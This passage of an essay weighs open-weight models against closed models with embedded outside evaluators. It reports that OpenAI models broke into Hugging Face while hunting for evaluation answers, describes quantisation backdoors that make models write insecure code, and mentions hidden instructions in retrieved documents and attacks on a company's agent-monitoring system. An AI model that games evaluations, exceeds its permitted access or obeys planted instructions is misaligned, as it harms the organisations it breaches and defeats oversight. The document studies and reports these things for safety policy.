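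Correcting a base model doesn't correct the models derived from it either. Suppose a hospital uses a quantised copy of a medical fine-tune. The developer has to correct the base, the fine-tuner has to repeat the medical training, someone has to quantise the result, and the hospital has to install it. If each acts 80% of the time, the correction reaches the hospital 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

The largest models are easier to replace because few organisations can run them. If seven hosts serve most Kimi K3 users, those hosts can move all of those users to a corrected version. When a small model runs on a hundred thousand laptops, each user has to replace their own copy.

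People can alter a model, including its safeguards, after someone has inspected it, so a favorable report on the original doesn't show that later copies are safe.

### One set of weights, many products

Even an unaltered model can behave differently from one product to the next. A company usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. One company might instruct the model to discuss only banking, and another might instruct it to play a character who never refuses. An inspector who tested the model with no system prompt hasn't tested how it behaves in either product.

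Giving a model tools increases the harm it can do. A model that can only write text might be tricked into drafting a fraudulent payment request, but if it controls a company's payment system, it can send the money. Many products also retrieve documents or web pages for the model to read, and anyone who can edit that material can hide instructions in it. The product's safety then depends partly on which documents the model reads and whether a person approves each payment.

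Quantisation changes a model's weights by rounding them. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever a certain sum is above zero, and three weights contribute 0.34, 0.34 and −0.66. The sum is 0.02, so the model refuses. After rounding to one decimal place, the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the model answers. Quantisation usually does little harm because most decisions aren't this close, but it can reverse close ones.

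Someone can also create this effect on purpose. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues made models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved, for example by writing insecure code, once a user quantised them with common software. Because quantised copies are so popular, an inspector who tests only the developer's original files could pass a model that misbehaves on most people's computers.

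### Is the host running the published model?

Customers rely on a host to run the model it advertises. A host can save money by quantising the model further, or can set it up incorrectly, and customers see only the answers.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed a test of whether a host is running the published weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights, collects several answers from each and measures how much the two sets differ. Language models pick words partly at random, so even identical models give different answers. The tester therefore shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and checks whether the original difference is larger than the differences between the shuffled sets.

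A few answers can be enough to detect a changed model. Suppose the published model begins its reply to some prompt with "Yes" 80% of the time, but a host's copy does so in only four of ten replies. The published model would produce a result that low only about 0.6% of the time. In experiments, Gao and colleagues typically detected a changed model about 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's weights.

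A mismatch doesn't prove that a host cheated or that its version is worse, but some differences are large. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition. According to Simon Willison's account, scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%. The lowest score came from a company that specialises in compressing models. Microsoft's service scored 80%, and one of its engineers blamed an outdated program that ignored the reasoning-effort setting.

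Moonshot AI published a test for hosts of Kimi K2 in September 2025, after users complained that the model was less reliable on some services than on others. The K2 Vendor Verifier sends each host the same requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks when the model uses a tool and whether the command is in a valid format. Some hosts produced many invalid commands. Small error rates matter because an agent may use tools dozens of times in one job. If 2% of its commands are invalid and it issues 50, it has a 36% chance of finishing without an invalid command (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Moonshot competes with these hosts and benefits when they look bad, but the hosts can run the published test and dispute the result.

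A host that wants to deceive customers can make detection harder by swapping in a cheaper model for only some requests, or by recognising test questions and answering those with the real model. Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based only on the text of the answers struggle to detect these tricks and mild quantisation. Comparing token probabilities works better, but many hosts don't provide them.

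All of these tests require either the weights or a service the tester already trusts. Customers of a closed model have no independent copy to compare with. Open weights therefore make hosts easier to check, though they also mean that more hosts need checking.

### What a file hash proves

A person who downloads a model can check the files with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of a terabyte file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash if the method is sound, as SHA-256 is. If a downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer published, the file is identical to the developer's.

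A matching hash doesn't show that a model is safe. Genuine copies of OpenSSL had matching hashes throughout the two years in which the software leaked passwords. A match also doesn't show who made the file, because someone who replaces a file on a website can replace the hash beside it. A digital signature deals with that problem, since only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

A mismatched hash does not show that something is wrong either, because quantising a model or converting it to another format changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. A hash is also little help to a host's customers, who never see the file that the host loads. The host can display the correct hash and run another model. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware as a possible solution. A chip would sign a statement of which program and weights it has loaded, but customers would then have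 to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

The open letter that Nvidia published in July 2026 argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The most direct evidence is a break-in at Hugging Face the same month, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the response in detail.

The intruder was a system of AI agents. It uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two faults in Hugging Face's dataset-processing code, then stole passwords for the company's cloud systems and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. The safeguards on closed models blocked this work because it involved submitting many real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its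 own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of days and didn't send the attacker's data or the stolen passwords outside its systems.

Hugging Face didn't yet know which model had powered the attack. The following week, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken in while trying to find the answers to an evaluation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't released. An open-weight model therefore helped Hugging Face defend itself against closed models, and keeping the closed models' weights private didn't prevent the attack.

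Still, this is one incident, and the victim, Hugging Face, is in the business of distributing open models. The closed models could have done the analysis if their providers had allowed it, so loosening restrictions for known security teams might also have worked, though Hugging Face would have had to send its data to a provider. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

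The incident also shows how quickly people can repair ordinary software. Hugging Face fixed both faults and rebuilt the affected machines. Because it runs the servers, the fixes protected every user immediately.

Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where defenders can't respond like this. In the statement Anthropic published, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, to show how slowly defences arrive even in the best case. Moderna's vaccine supports his point. Scientists settled its design within two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December. Trials and manufacturing took almost all of those eleven months, so an AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days.

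A capable model could therefore give attackers and defenders the same knowledge and still favour attackers, if attackers mainly lack knowledge and defenders mainly lack time. The letter's analogy with software security doesn't address this. But Amodei presents this as a worry and doesn't measure how much any existing open-weight model would help someone make a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which downloading a model doesn't provide.

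The balance of benefit and risk probably differs by field. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find their own flaws first, although the last 3% of systems left unpatched after Heartbleed show that many are slow to act. In biology, the case for testing before release is much stronger, because a mistake there does serious harm that can't be undone. Outside inspectors don't help with pre-release testing, since most of them start looking only after the weights are public.

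Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular" training as a possible alternative to recalling a model. Such methods generally aim to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the network, which the developer can leave out of the release. He calls them promising but doesn't claim that they solve the problem.

### Inviting inspectors into closed companies

Outsiders can also inspect a model whose weights are unpublished, if the developer gives them access. Until recently, this usually meant a short test just before release. When GPT-5 was tested in 2025, the longest continuous access any outside tester had was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Some testers could use versions without safety filters, or without the training that makes a model refuse.

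Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and a developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo tests models for deception and sells this kind of evaluation, but its argument also applies to downloaded weights. Someone can study a downloaded model for years without learning how the developer used or monitored earlier versions.

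The Hugging Face attack led closed developers to promise outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access".

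Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Open-weight releases do disclose the architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

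Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, and that the two already run a joint business group. An earlier open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

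OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

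These assessors will see things no open-weight release includes, such as unreleased models, monitoring records and selected training data. But the terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and concludes that the programme is welcome but doesn't fulfil the promise.

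Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR story, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, said Altman had overpromised and OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

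| | Downloaded open weights | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors | Nobody | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Can they change and retrain the model? | Yes, without limits | Within agreed access | Within agreed access |
| Can they examine how the developer trained it? | Only if the developer publishes this | Yes, with exceptions | Selected data and records |
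| Can they publish freely? | Yes | Subject to narrow redactions | Subject to redactions and limits on employee interviews |
| Can the developer correct the model for everyone? | No | Yes | Yes |

Outside evaluators with inside access have found faults that weights could not reveal, because the faults were in the systems around the models. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found several. The company can repair such a system without retraining a model, but outsiders have to rely on the company or the evaluator to learn whether it did.

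The arrangement's weakness is that it is voluntary. A company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the evaluator's access, whereas nobody can take downloaded weights away from a critic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators, risk assessments and audits.

An open-weight developer could also invite inspectors, and has more reason than a closed one to do so before release, because it can't correct copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI did this in a limited way with gpt-oss. METR reviewed the experiments OpenAI used to judge the model's risks, recommended changes and later published OpenAI's response. Kimi K3's official test results came out only days before its weights, which left Moonshot little time to fix what the testers had found.
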